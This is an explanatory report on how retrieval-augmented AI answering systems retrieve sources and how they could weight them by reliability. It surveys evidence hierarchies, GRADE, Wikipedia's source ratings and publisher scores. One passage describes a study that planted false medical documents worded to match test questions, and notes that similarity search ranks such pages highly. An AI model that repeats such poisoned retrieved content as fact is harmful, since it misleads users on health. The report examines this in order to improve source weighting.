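# Weighting sources by reliability in AI answering systems

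## How an answering system finds its sources, and why relevance is not reliability

An AI answering system replies to a question in ordinary language with a written answer, usually with links to documents. It writes the answer with a language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of existing text. Most such systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model draws on documents the system fetches for the question as well as on what it learned in training. These documents can include dictionary entries, peer-reviewed studies, expert analyses and social media posts. Weighting sources by reliability means giving more influence on the answer to sources whose claims more often turn out to be true. Standard RAG ranks documents by how closely they match the question, not by how reliable they are, so a false document can rank highly.

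### Retrieved text and training memory

In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the term RAG for a system with two kinds of memory. One was the model itself, whose numerical parameters held a good deal of factual knowledge after training, in a form that nobody can read directly. The other was a searchable index of Wikipedia, which the researchers could inspect and replace with a newer one when the facts changed.

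Sources are easier to weigh for retrieved text than for what a model learned in training, because training mostly does not preserve where information came from. A model may have been trained on a textbook, a pharmacy leaflet and thousands of web pages that all state that antibiotics do not act on viruses, but its parameters keep no list of them. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, that such a model "cannot point to the passage that supports a right answer". Its knowledge also stops where its training stopped. A retrieved passage comes from a document with an address, and often a publisher and a date, which provide at least some basis for judging its reliability.

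Models also guess when they lack the answer, which is a large part of the case for retrieval. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures guessing with a set of factual questions. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, gives a "hallucination rate" of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this rate as wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals, not of all responses. A model with that rate that got 70 out of 100 questions right would answer about 18 wrongly and decline or half-answer the other 12. The rate varies widely between models. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put it at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

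Retrieval reduces the need to guess, but the system still uses what it learned in training. In one set of questions, Lewis and colleagues found that their system correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved document contained the correct answer. It can only have done so by drawing on its parameters. When the system wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway, it relied on particular documents for the first word of each book title, and then their influence levelled off. Given only the words "The Sun", the model completed the title *The Sun Also Rises* without any documents. So part of a cited sentence's content may still come from training. The model had 400 million parameters. Current models are far larger and presumably have much more learned information to draw on.

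### One question through the pipeline

When someone asks a health information service whether antibiotics shorten a cold, much of the work that determines the answer has already been done.

The service began by splitting its documents into passages so that it could search units of a workable size. Lewis and colleagues cut every Wikipedia article into 100-word passages, which produced 21 million of them. Splitting at a fixed length is fast and predictable, but it cuts text in the middle of a thought, as Tang and colleagues note, and each passage enters the index without its surroundings. A claim may therefore be separated from information needed to judge its reliability, such as the author's name, the date of the guideline or a warning that the page is satire. Some newer systems process the whole document first and derive the passages' representations from that, which requires one long computation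 per document. This preserves more of the context but does not add a record of who wrote the text.

Next, a program called an encoder turns each passage into a vector, or embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning. Training adjusts the encoder so that a question and a passage that answers it have similar vectors. The service stores the passage vectors in an index.

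The system may rewrite a question before searching, since people's questions are short and often worded differently from the documents that answer them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this step as turning the question into one or more precise search queries. In one variant, the model drafts a hypothetical answer and searches with that, on the theory that a document looks more like an answer than a question. The model writes the draft from training memory, so it may be wrong. If the draft says "antibiotics shorten a cold by two days", the search will favour documents that resemble that sentence. Tang and colleagues warn more generally that the retriever will match generated text whether or not the collection supports it.

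The system then turns the query into a vector too and fetches the passages whose vectors lie nearest, a method called dense retrieval. It can match the question about colds to a passage on "antimicrobial treatment of viral upper respiratory infection", which shares no important word with it. Sparse retrieval, the older method, matches exact terms and gives rare words more weight. It would miss that passage, but it does better with drug names and identifiers. Many systems run both and merge the two rankings, because the methods fail on different queries.

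This first search returns a broad set of candidates, and a reranker then reorders them by a second score before the model reads them. A common reranker is the cross-encoder, which reads the question and one passage together and scores the pair. According to *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026), this is more precise than comparing separately computed embeddings of the two. A cross-encoder is too slow to run on millions of passages, so it scores only the candidates from the first search.

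Finally, the system places the best passages in the model's prompt, along with the question and an instruction to answer with a citation for each claim. It usually includes only a few passages, because models make poor use of very long inputs and each extra passage adds processing time. Lewis and colleagues used five or ten in training.

In the systems described so far, the designer sets the sequence of stages in advance. In newer agentic systems, the model decides whether to search, what to search for, which source to consult and when to stop reading. The stages remain the same, as Tang and colleagues stress, but the model schedules them instead of the designer. An agentic system asked about antibiotics might search once, find a forum thread and then look for a guideline, or it might stop at the thread.

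### What a similarity score measures

The usual score for nearness is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors. For a question *q* and a passage *d* it is

sim(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖),

where the top of the fraction multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom corrects for their lengths. A score of 1 means that the two point in the same direction, and 0 means that they have nothing in common.

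In a simplified example, each vector has two numbers instead of hundreds and a length of one, so the bottom of the fraction is 1. The question about colds is at (0.80, 0.60). A forum post at (0.60, 0.80) scores 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.96. A clinical guideline at (0.96, 0.28) scores 0.94, and a page about pruning roses at (−0.60, 0.80) scores 0. The search correctly rejects the page about roses, but it also ranks the forum post above the guideline, by a margin that reflects wording and emphasis.

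Suppose the guideline contains the sentence "Antibiotics do not shorten the common cold" and the post contains "Antibiotics shorten the common cold by three days". Although the sentences contradict each other, their vectors are likely to lie close together because they are about the same thing and share most of their words. The post may even score higher, because people who write forum posts tend to use the same everyday words as people who type questions, whereas a guideline may use terms such as "acute viral rhinopharyngitis". Nothing in the formula refers to the author, the publisher or the evidence. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) also point out, in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, that a retriever that uses similarity alone has no signal to show whether a peer-reviewed guideline is more credible than an AI-generated post on the same topic.

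They also tested it on a collection of 120 health documents, including ten they had planted, which contained misleading or false medical claims written to closely match the test questions. They put ten questions to an ordinary similarity search and looked at the top five results for each. On average, 1.6 of the five results (32%) were planted documents. The paper's text reports at least one planted document for nine of the ten questions, although its question-by-question figures show at least one for all ten. The experiment is small, and its design makes failure likely because false documents aimed at the exact questions made up a twelfth of the collection. It cannot show how often this happens on the open web, but it does show that similarity search does nothing to filter out a false page written with a particular question in mind.

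*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2024 report that Perplexity, a commercial answering system, had spread misinformation after retrieving AI-generated spam blogs. The paper's own example is a passage that blames COVID-19 on 5G phone networks. A standard system may well retrieve it when asked what causes COVID-19, because the passage names the disease and offers a cause.

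Exact-word search doesn't measure reliability either. BM25, the standard sparse method, scores a passage by how often the query's words occur in it and how rare those words are elsewhere. *Evaluating Factual Density in Multi-Source RAG* (2026), a study of medical answering, observes that neither BM25 nor cosine similarity is designed to measure factual quality. A cross-encoder could in principle learn to detect more, since it processes the full text of the passage together with the question, but what it learns depends on its training examples, and the common ones reward a match of subject. MS MARCO, a large collection of search questions with judged passages, is annotated only for topical relevance, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) points out. Training on such labels makes a reranker better at judging whether the post is about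 antibiotics and colds, but doesn't teach it to judge whether the post is right.

### Relevance, reliability and credibility

Three words need to stay apart from here on, because everyday speech lets them run together.

Relevance is how closely a passage matches the subject of the question, whether or not the passage is true. The false forum post is highly relevant to the question about colds, while a flawless trial of a blood pressure drug is almost irrelevant to it.

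Reliability is how often a source's claims of a given kind turn out to be true. If a pharmacist checks 200 dosage statements in a drug handbook and finds 196 correct, the handbook is 98% reliable on dosages, but the check doesn't show how reliable it is on the history of medicine. Because reliability is a rate over many claims, it can't establish whether any particular claim is true. The handbook still got four dosages wrong, and even a very unreliable internet forum is sometimes right.

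Credibility is how believable a source appears to a reader or a model. A supplement shop can publish a page with a photograph of a doctor, a list of references and a sober tone, and many people will believe it even though it may be very unreliable. Conversely, a careful specialist who writes in lower case on a personal blog may seem less credible than they are reliable. Reputation is a matter of credibility. Hwang and colleagues object to a method that rates sources by reputation, partly because reputation does not necessarily reflect reliability and partly because many sources have little or no reputation.

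Search research has measured relevance far more than the other two. The TREC Health Misinformation tracks from 2020 and 2021 are an exception. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* uses these two test collections because they separate helpful documents from harmful ones. A helpful document must agree with the medical consensus and answer the question with correct, credible and useful information. A harmful document in these collections can be as relevant as a helpful one.

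The same problem affects how developers check finished answers. A common test measures whether the answer is faithful to the retrieved passages. *Evaluating Factual Density in Multi-Source RAG* notes that this test detects when a model invents things that aren't in the passages, but not whether the passages themselves are reliable. An answer that repeats the forum post word for word and links to it correctly would pass.

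### Where reliability can enter

Reliability can be judged at five points in the pipeline. The first is the choice of collection, since whoever builds the index decides what goes into it. A hospital, for example, could admit only clinical guidelines. Lewis and colleagues in effect made such a choice by taking every passage in their index from Wikipedia, so their retriever never had to rank an encyclopedia against a spam blog. Restricting the collection also reduces coverage, and they note that Wikipedia alone cannot answer some of the questions in MS MARCO. A system that searches the open web has wider coverage, but its sources include spam blogs.

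The system can also attach a reliability score to each source, either before anyone asks a question or during the search. The score has no effect until a later step uses it. The obvious step is ranking, where source-aware reranking combines the reliability score with the similarity score so that the guideline can rank above the post. Another is generation, where the model may receive passages with or without source labels, and may follow one passage over another or tell the reader that they disagree. The last is citation, where a provenance record can show the reader where each claim came from and let someone check that the cited passage supports it.

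Each step works only with the sources that earlier steps passed on, so these places are not interchangeable. If three forum posts and two news items fill the prompt, an instruction to prefer guidelines will not help, because the model has no guideline to read. A citation helps only a reader who follows it. In agentic systems the order is somewhat less strict, since a model that recognises its sources as weak can search again.

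Most methods of weighting sources don't affect what the model learned in training. A developer can remove a bad website from the index in an afternoon, but cannot remove its claims from the model's parameters in the same way. Source scores and rankings apply only to passages, whereas information from training enters without a label when the model generates an answer, and mixes there with whatever the search has found.

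## What dictionaries, peer-reviewed studies, expert analysis and social media can each establish

Before a system can give reliable passages more influence, someone has to decide which passages are reliable. The easiest starting point is the source type, which is usually clear from the web address or the publisher's name. Source types differ in who checks a claim before it appears. Several editors work on a dictionary entry, outside specialists read a journal article, one editor may read an analyst's column, and only the author checks a social media post. Each kind of check covers only some kinds of claim, so these differences don't produce a single ranking that holds for every claim.

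### Dictionaries

Lexicographers base dictionary definitions on examples of how people use words. They collect sentences that contain a word, today mostly from very large text databases, sort them by what the writer seems to mean, and draft a definition for each group. Other editors review the draft, and outside specialists may check technical terms. This process tests whether the definition fits the way people use the word, so a good dictionary is strong evidence on meaning, spelling and pronunciation. A historical dictionary such as the *Oxford English Dictionary* also gives the date of the first known use of each sense.

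A dictionary entry records what speakers mean by a word, and the people who compile it don't test claims about the world. An entry may define "detox" as a treatment that rids the body of toxins, whether or not any such treatment works. A language model that receives this entry as a passage for the question "Do detox teas work?" could easily answer that they rid the body of toxins, and cite a respected dictionary for it.

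Dictionaries can be incomplete or wrong even about what words mean. Editors want to see a word in use many times before they write an entry, so new slang can circulate for years without one. A general dictionary is also a poor guide to words that a law or a profession defines for itself, such as "employee" or "significant". Editors also make mistakes. In 1934 *Webster's New International Dictionary* included the word "dord", meaning density, because someone had misread a note that "D or d" could stand for density, and the staff took about five years to notice.

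### Peer-reviewed studies

Journal editors send promising studies to specialists in the field, usually two or three, who judge the method and whether the conclusions follow from the results. Reviewers can ask for changes or recommend rejection. This stops many weak papers and improves others, but reviewers very rarely repeat the work, and often they couldn't even repeat the calculations. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises SCORE, a programme in which 865 researchers assessed published claims from the social and behavioural sciences. In a sample of 600 papers, the data were available for only 24%.

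Some SCORE teams tested reproducibility by repeating the original analysis on the same data. For 143 papers, they got at least approximately the same result in 74% of cases and precisely the same result in 54%. The rate of at least approximate agreement was 91% when the original researchers had shared both data and code, and 38% when the team had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Other teams tested robustness. For each of 100 papers, at least five analysts took the original data and chose their own reasonable way of analysing it. They reached the original conclusion in 74% of these analyses, found no effect or an unclear result in 24%, and found the opposite effect in 2%.

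Replication is more demanding because it means asking the same question with new data. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) describes attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. For every claim, the original researchers had found an effect. The replicating teams used the original materials where they could, and other researchers reviewed their plans in advance. The typical attempt had enough data to give it a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size.

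The teams found a statistically significant effect with the original pattern for 151 of the 274 claims (55.1%). The figure was 49.3% when each paper was counted once, regardless of how many of its claims the teams tested. For 24 claims, the new data showed a statistically significant effect in the opposite direction.

The effects were also smaller in the replications. The median effect, measured as a correlation from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one), was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so the typical effect fell from about 6% of the variation to 1%. An answering system that repeats an effect size from one of the original studies is likely to overstate it, even if the effect is real.

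These results don't show that half of published claims are false. Tyner and colleagues picked only positive results, and chance had made some of those look stronger than they were, so some decline was to be expected. Feasibility also shaped the sample. Of 1,500 eligible papers, teams started on 198 and finished 164. The success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen ways of judging success. In sports and exercise science, *Reflections on Conducting a Large Replication Project in Sports and Exercise Science* reports that 56% of 25 replications matched the original on statistical significance. Bradford writes in *The Scientist* that replication projects in biology reproduce less than half of results. These figures don't carry over to physics or to large drug trials, where methods and sample sizes differ.

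Peer review also cannot recover unpublished studies. When Tyner and colleagues looked at every outcome in 200 papers, they estimated that 89.6% of 3,066 claims were statistically significant, which fits a well-documented preference for positive results. A system may therefore retrieve ten studies that all found an effect because the studies that found none never reached a journal, and reranking cannot recover them. A paper's standing can also change after publication, through failed replications, criticism or occasionally retraction. Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* describes the retraction of one widely cited paper.

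### Expert analysis

In expert analysis, a specialist interprets evidence without presenting a new study. Examples include a bank's economic forecast, a security researcher's blog post and a doctor's newspaper column. Checks on this work range from a think tank's internal review to none at all. Expert analysis is often the best source available when events move faster than research, or when a question requires combining several kinds of evidence. Its reliability depends heavily on the field and on whether the expert is writing within it.

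Experts in some fields find out sooner than others when they are wrong. A weather forecaster learns every day whether yesterday's forecast was right, while someone who predicts the fall of a government may wait years and can then excuse a wrong prediction by saying it nearly happened. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. On average, they were less accurate than simple statistical rules that extended past trends, and the experts the media sought most tended to be less accurate than their colleagues.

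Experts did considerably better in SCORE, where two projects had people forecast which published findings would replicate. Participants in one project discussed each claim in structured groups, and those in the other traded bets on the outcome. The Center for Open Science reports success rates of 76% and 78% on each method's best measure, compared with 50% for a coin toss. These forecasters had a narrow question, a published claim to examine and a procedure for pooling many opinions, all of which a lone columnist lacks. The result therefore supports trusting pooled forecasts with a track record much more than it supports trusting any one expert.

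SCORE also tried three automated methods of predicting replication, and none was consistently effective. The programme began in 2019, so the result doesn't show what current language models could do. But developers shouldn't assume that a model can predict from a study's text alone whether it will replicate.

A source's interests are hardest to adjust for when that source also knows the most about the subject. The engineers who designed a phone probably understand its battery better than any reviewer, but they work for the company that would pay for a recall.

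### Social media

Nobody checks most social media posts before they appear. Platforms remove some later and other users may add corrections, but by then a search engine may have indexed the original. A post is direct evidence that an account published certain words. If the author is genuine, it is also first-hand evidence of what happened to them, and for some questions it is the best evidence available. People who have had a knee operation can describe the third week of recovery in more detail than a trial would normally record, and passengers may post about a stopped train before the operator announces it.

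Social media posts are poor evidence of what caused something. Someone who takes antibiotics on the third day of a cold and feels well on the seventh may sincerely report that the tablets worked, but most colds clear up in about a week anyway. A trial accounts for this by comparing people who took the drug with similar people who did not. Posts lack that comparison group, even when a thousand people report the same thing.

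Social media posts also don't show how common something is. Suppose 400 owners of a new phone complain that it shuts down with a third of its charge left, and the maker has sold 2 million. The fault affects 0.02% of phones if every affected owner posted, but 2% if only one in a hundred did. Some posts may also be made up, for example by a competitor.

### Medicine's hierarchy of evidence and GRADE

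Doctors have been grading evidence formally since at least 1979, when the Canadian Task Force on the Periodic Health Examination sorted it into three levels. Randomised controlled trials were at the top and the opinions of respected authorities at the bottom. Researchers have since proposed more than 80 hierarchies. Trisha Greenhalgh's version of 1997 runs, slightly simplified, from strongest to weakest:

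1. Systematic reviews and meta-analyses, which gather the trials on a question and often combine their results.
2. Randomised controlled trials, which decide by chance who gets the treatment.
3. Cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time and compare those with and without some exposure.
4. Case-control studies, which compare the histories of people who have a disease with those of people who do not.
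5. Cross-sectional surveys, which measure people at a single moment.
6. Case reports, which describe individual patients.

The order reflects how much room each design leaves for bias. Random assignment makes the groups in a trial alike on average, even in traits nobody measured. In a cohort study, people who take vitamins may also exercise more and smoke less, which makes it harder to tell whether the vitamins improved their health. All six designs appear in peer-reviewed journals, so a system with a single tier for journal articles would give a report on one patient the same weight as a review of forty trials.

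GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) replaces a fixed ranking of study types with a procedure for rating evidence. A group of methodologists and clinicians began work on it in 2000, and more than 100 organisations, including the World Health Organization, now use or endorse it. Assessors take one outcome at a time, such as days of illness, and gather the studies that measured it. They initially rate this evidence "high" if it comes from randomised trials and "low" if it comes from observational studies, in which researchers watch what happens without intervening.

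The assessors then look for reasons to move it down, by one or two levels for each serious problem. GRADE has five such reasons:

- weaknesses in how researchers ran the studies
- results that disagree with one another
- indirect evidence, for example from different patients or doses
- imprecise estimates
- signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished

Assessors can also raise the rating of observational evidence if the effect is large, if higher doses bring larger effects, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect instead of creating it. The final rating is high, moderate, low or very low. "High" means that the assessors are very confident that the true effect lies close to the estimate, and "very low" means that they have hardly any confidence in the estimate.

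Under GRADE, the evidence from five small trials of a new migraine drug would start at high. If most patients could guess from the side effects which tablet they had received, the rating would drop to moderate. If the trials also included only 200 people in total, and the results were consistent with both a large benefit and none, it would drop again to low. Ratings can also rise, as with the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. No one can ethically assign people to smoke, so this evidence is observational and starts at low. But smokers' risk is more than ten times that of people who have never smoked, and GRADE allows a rise of two levels for a more than fivefold difference, which takes the rating to high.

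The philosopher Jacob Stegenga disputes that meta-analyses belong at the top of the hierarchies, and John Worrall and Nancy Cartwright question the assumption that randomised trials must rank near the top. Even within evidence-based medicine, the order depends on the question. For side effects, systematic reviews of good observational studies rank level with reviews of trials, because trials are often too small or too short to detect rare harms.

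### When a doctor posts a video

A doctor's YouTube video is both expert analysis and social media. In *The Quality of Evidence of and Engagement With Video Medical Claims* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2026), Kang, Lee and colleagues graded the claims health professionals make in such videos. In June 2025 they searched YouTube for videos on cancer and diabetes, using Korean search terms. They kept videos in Korean or English that were made by a health professional, had at least 10,000 views and contained a specific claim about treatment, diagnosis or prevention. This left 309 videos by 106 creators, and physicians had made three quarters of the videos.

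Two researchers identified the main claim in each video and looked up any source the speaker cited. If the speaker cited nothing, or only said something like "studies show", the researchers searched the medical literature for the best evidence in favour of the claim. They graded the evidence on a scale adapted from GRADE. Grade A required a systematic review, a meta-analysis or a guideline from a major health organisation. Grade D meant the claim rested only on anecdote, personal experience or bare assertion.

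Kang and colleagues gave 193 claims (62.5%) a D and 61 (19.7%) an A. A claim graded D may still be true, since the grade measures how well evidence supports it. The sample covers only popular videos on two diseases, and the researchers acknowledge that some boundaries between grades are subjective. But they searched for evidence on the speakers' behalf, so the high share of Ds is less likely to reflect only a failure to cite sources.

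Signals that a system might use as shortcuts were weak guides to the evidence grades. Raw view counts did not differ significantly between grades. After adjustment for channel size, age and length, grade D videos had about 35% more views than grade A videos, though the statistical evidence was borderline. Three standard checklists for health information, which cover matters such as authorship, disclosure and clarity, mostly measured credibility as this report uses the term, and correlated only weakly with the evidence grades (0.11 to 0.23).

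*Evaluating YouTube Videos With Prophylactic Mastectomy Content* is more favourable to doctors, rating their videos as good and patients' videos as poor and misleading. The two findings are compatible, because doctors may explain an operation far better than patients do and still make many claims with little evidence behind them. A system therefore needs to record the speaker and the platform separately, and to check the evidence as well. In Kang and colleagues' sample, giving health professionals extra weight would have promoted 193 poorly supported claims, and penalising YouTube would have demoted 61 well-supported ones.

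### Wikipedia's list of perennial sources

Wikipedia's volunteer editors mostly grade publishers. Since 2018 they have collected the outcomes of their recurring arguments in Wikipedia's list of perennial sources, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*. A rating starts with an editor who questions a source on a public noticeboard. Others bring evidence about its record, such as invented stories or a habit of correcting errors, and sometimes they open a formal request for comment. Once the discussion has produced a consensus, editors add the source to the list with a status, a short summary of the reasoning and links to the debates. The categories are:

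- **Generally reliable:** independent publishers with a reputation for checking facts, such as *The New York Times* and Al Jazeera.
- **Marginally reliable:** sources on which editors reached no consensus or attached conditions, such as *Salon*.
- **Generally unreliable:** sources that editors should normally avoid, including many sites where users write the content.
- **Deprecated:** sources that editors may use only in rare cases. The *Daily Mail* became the first in 2017.
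- **Blacklisted:** sites that people have persistently abused, usually by posting spam links.

Wikipedia's status template for perennial sources, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources/Status*, has four ratings and a separate flag for blacklisting, so a site can be both deprecated and blacklisted. According to Wikipedia's page on deprecated sources, editors can technically still add a deprecated source, but a link to a blacklisted one produces an error message. The five categories therefore don't form a single scale, and a developer who scored them from five to one would be treating blacklisting, a form of spam control, as the lowest degree of reliability.

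The editors of Wikipedia's list of perennial sources also warn against applying it mechanically. They advise readers to check the written summaries as well as the status icons, and the original discussions if in doubt, because "context matters tremendously". A good rating does not mean that every article from a source is acceptable. Some uses of poorly rated sources are still allowed, such as citing the *Daily Mail* about itself. The list covers only publications that editors have discussed repeatedly, so a specialist journal's absence is not evidence for or against its reliability.

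Many ratings apply only to a particular topic or period, so a single score per website would lose information. Editors consider the *New York Post* marginally reliable on entertainment and generally unreliable on everything else. They rate the technology site CNET generally reliable up to October 2020, when a new owner took over, and generally unreliable from November 2022, when it began publishing error-filled articles written by AI.

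The ratings come from discussion, so they also depend on who takes part. A 2017 editorial in *The Times* attributed the *Daily Mail* decision to dislike of the paper's opinions more than concern for accuracy. Wikipedia's language editions also differ. The Persian edition relies heavily on Iranian state media, some of which the English edition has deprecated.

### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

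On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal AI model on GitHub. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes them as reporting progress on 372 problems. A system that ranks sources by type would place them low, because a company published its own product's work without peer review. But OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says many of the proofs came with versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) puts the share of papers with Lean code at about 45%.

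The reason to trust proofs checked in Lean is that Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, whereas a human referee may skim a routine step or miss a wrong sign. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code, but three withdrawals among roughly 400 manuscripts without code are too few to prove much about error rates.

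The check covers only the statement written in the code, so someone has to compare that with the statement in the paper. Xena illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean allows *a*, *b* and *c* to be zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, although it would reject any attempted proof. A different mistake could turn a hard theorem into an easy one, and Lean would correctly certify a proof of the easy one.

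For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper's main result is a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary, so the Lean check does not establish the conjecture. Someone also has to run the code. When Anthropic asked the blog's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory, and the author had to borrow a 96-core machine to compile the proof.

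An answering system should therefore count a Lean check as evidence only for the theorem it covers, not for the whole manuscript. If the code states the theorem and Lean accepts the proof, a file on GitHub is better evidence for that theorem than an article in a leading journal that only human referees have read. A ranking by place of publication would put the article first.

### Four questions, four orders

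The table below gives a reasonable order for consulting the source types on four questions, where 1 means first and a dash means the type is of little use.

| Question | Dictionary | Peer-reviewed studies | Expert analysis | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does "rizz" mean? | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Do antibiotics shorten a cold? | – | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Who is likely to win next month's election? | – | 2 | 1 | 3 |
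| Does this new phone have a battery fault? | – | – | 2 | 1 |

A dictionary entry for "rizz", a slang word for charm, summarizes many examples that editors have compared. Social media posts show the word in use, but any one writer may be joking or mistaken. If the word were a month old, an answering system would have to put posts first, and perhaps Urban Dictionary too. Wikipedia's list of perennial sources rates Urban Dictionary as generally unreliable because users write all of it. That rating makes sense for an encyclopedia, but the people who use new slang are the ones who know what it means.

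A systematic review of trials is the best source for the question about colds. Expert analysis ranks just below it if it is a clinical guideline based on such reviews, but much lower if it is one doctor's opinion in a video. Recovery stories rank last, though patients' posts would rank higher if the person asked what it is like to take a particular antibiotic for ten days.

Before an election, the best available answer about its result is a probability from forecasters who combine current polls and have a public record of earlier forecasts, because no source can establish the result in advance. Commentators without such a record deserve less weight. Peer-reviewed studies can show how far past polls missed, but they usually appear too late to include this month's polls. Social media users are not a representative sample of voters, and campaigns have an incentive to make their side look larger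 there.

In the week a phone goes on sale, there are no peer-reviewed studies of it, and reviewers may have tried only a few units. If the phone shuts down early, owners are the first to know. Many separate reports with the same details are decent evidence that the fault exists. A few weeks later, a repair specialist who has opened several faulty phones may know more about the fault than all of the owners.

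Social media ranks last for the question about the cold but first for the one about the phone, and the dictionary ranks first for the slang word but adds almost nothing on the other questions. A source type's tier therefore depends on the question, so a system has to work out what kind of question it has received before it can apply a tier. Some questions need two rankings. Someone who asks "Why does my new phone shut down at 30%?" probably wants to know whether other owners have the same problem and what causes it. Owners' posts are the best evidence for the first but among the worst for the second.

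## How a source gets a reliability score

Tiers based on source type are coarse. A careful local newspaper and a careless one fall into the same tier, and so do a repair specialist and a rival company's employee who post about a faulty phone. To tell them apart, an answering system needs a score for each source. It can take the score from people who rate publishers, compute it from links or text, ask a language model, learn it from users' feedback, or infer it from how often sources agree. Some of these methods measure popularity or credibility more than reliability.

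### Published ratings

The simplest method is to use existing ratings. NewsGuard is a US company whose analysts check news sites against nine criteria, including whether a site publishes false content, corrects its errors and separates news from opinion. It scores sites out of 100 and treats anything below 60 as unreliable, according to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*. Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) is a volunteer project that covers more than 10,000 media sources, journalists, politicians and countries, according to *Request a Note* (2025). MBFC grades factual reporting on a 10-point scale where higher numbers mean worse reporting, so a developer who combines the two lists has to reverse one of the scales. The system then looks up the web address of each retrieved passage and attaches the publisher's score.

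Raters agree fairly well on which sites are better than others. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings, including those of NewsGuard and MBFC. The correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 means perfect agreement. The sets can still differ sharply on a single site, especially a partisan one. On a common scale from 0 to 1, MBFC gave the left-wing site Common Dreams 0.75, while a panel of professional fact-checkers gave it 0.03 and the right-wing site Breitbart 0.18.

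Lin and colleagues then merged the lists into one score for each of 11,520 sites. They estimated each site's missing ratings from the ones it had, and used principal component analysis to find the single number that best captures what the ratings have in common. That number accounted for 68% of the variation in the ratings.

Many later studies use the merged score but set different cutoffs for labeling sites. Fox News scores 0.53, which is "high-quality" in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), where the cutoff is 0.5, but "questionable" in *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026), where "reliable" requires a score above 0.66. An answering system can avoid some of this arbitrariness by using the score itself instead of a label.

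The main weakness of publisher ratings is that they give everything on a site the same score. Lin and colleagues point out that unreliable sites often republish accurate stories from news agencies, and that even good newspapers vary. Separate ratings for separate topics, as on Wikipedia's list of perennial sources, solve part of this problem.

### Political bias and missing publishers

Critics object that ratings reflect the political and cultural views of the people who make them. In November 2024 Brendan Carr, then a member of the US Federal Communications Commission, called NewsGuard part of a "censorship cartel". NewsGuard replies that it applies the same apolitical criteria to every site, asks a site for comment before marking it down, and gives high scores to many conservative publishers. MBFC publishes its method and rates political leaning separately from factual reporting.

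Scores differ along political lines. For popular news sites on Facebook, *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) reports a correlation of −0.35 between a site's merged quality score and how far its audience leans to the right. This pattern could arise because raters are harsher on right-wing sites or because those sites publish more false stories. Agreement among the lists doesn't show which explanation is right, because a bias that all the raters share would remain in the merged score, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge.

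A better test is to have people with different politics do the rating. In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues found that US conservatives on Twitter shared more links to low-quality sites than liberals did, even when all-Republican panels rated the sites' quality. This is good evidence that liberal raters don't account for the whole difference, though it doesn't show that any particular site has the right score.

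Cultural bias is harder to measure because some of it consists of missing ratings. *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024) used the merged list to study news results in three countries. The list had scores for 1,261 of 3,082 UK and US sources (40.9%) and lacked them for most Brazilian sources, so the researchers left Brazil out of that part of the analysis. The gap matters less for large publishers. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, 71.5% of the news sites cited by AI search systems had a score, and those sites received 80.8% of the news citations.

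When a source has no rating, recording it as unrated and looking for other evidence about it is safer than assigning a default score. A score of zero would put a village newspaper in Portuguese on the same level as a site known for hoaxes, while an average score would overrate a week-old spam site.

### Links between sites and page content

Computer programs can score far more sites than human raters can. PageRank, the link score on which Google built its search engine, rates a page highly if many pages link to it, and gives more weight to links from highly rated pages. This mostly measures popularity. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) reports that 14 of the 15 gossip sites it checked were in the top 15% of websites by PageRank.

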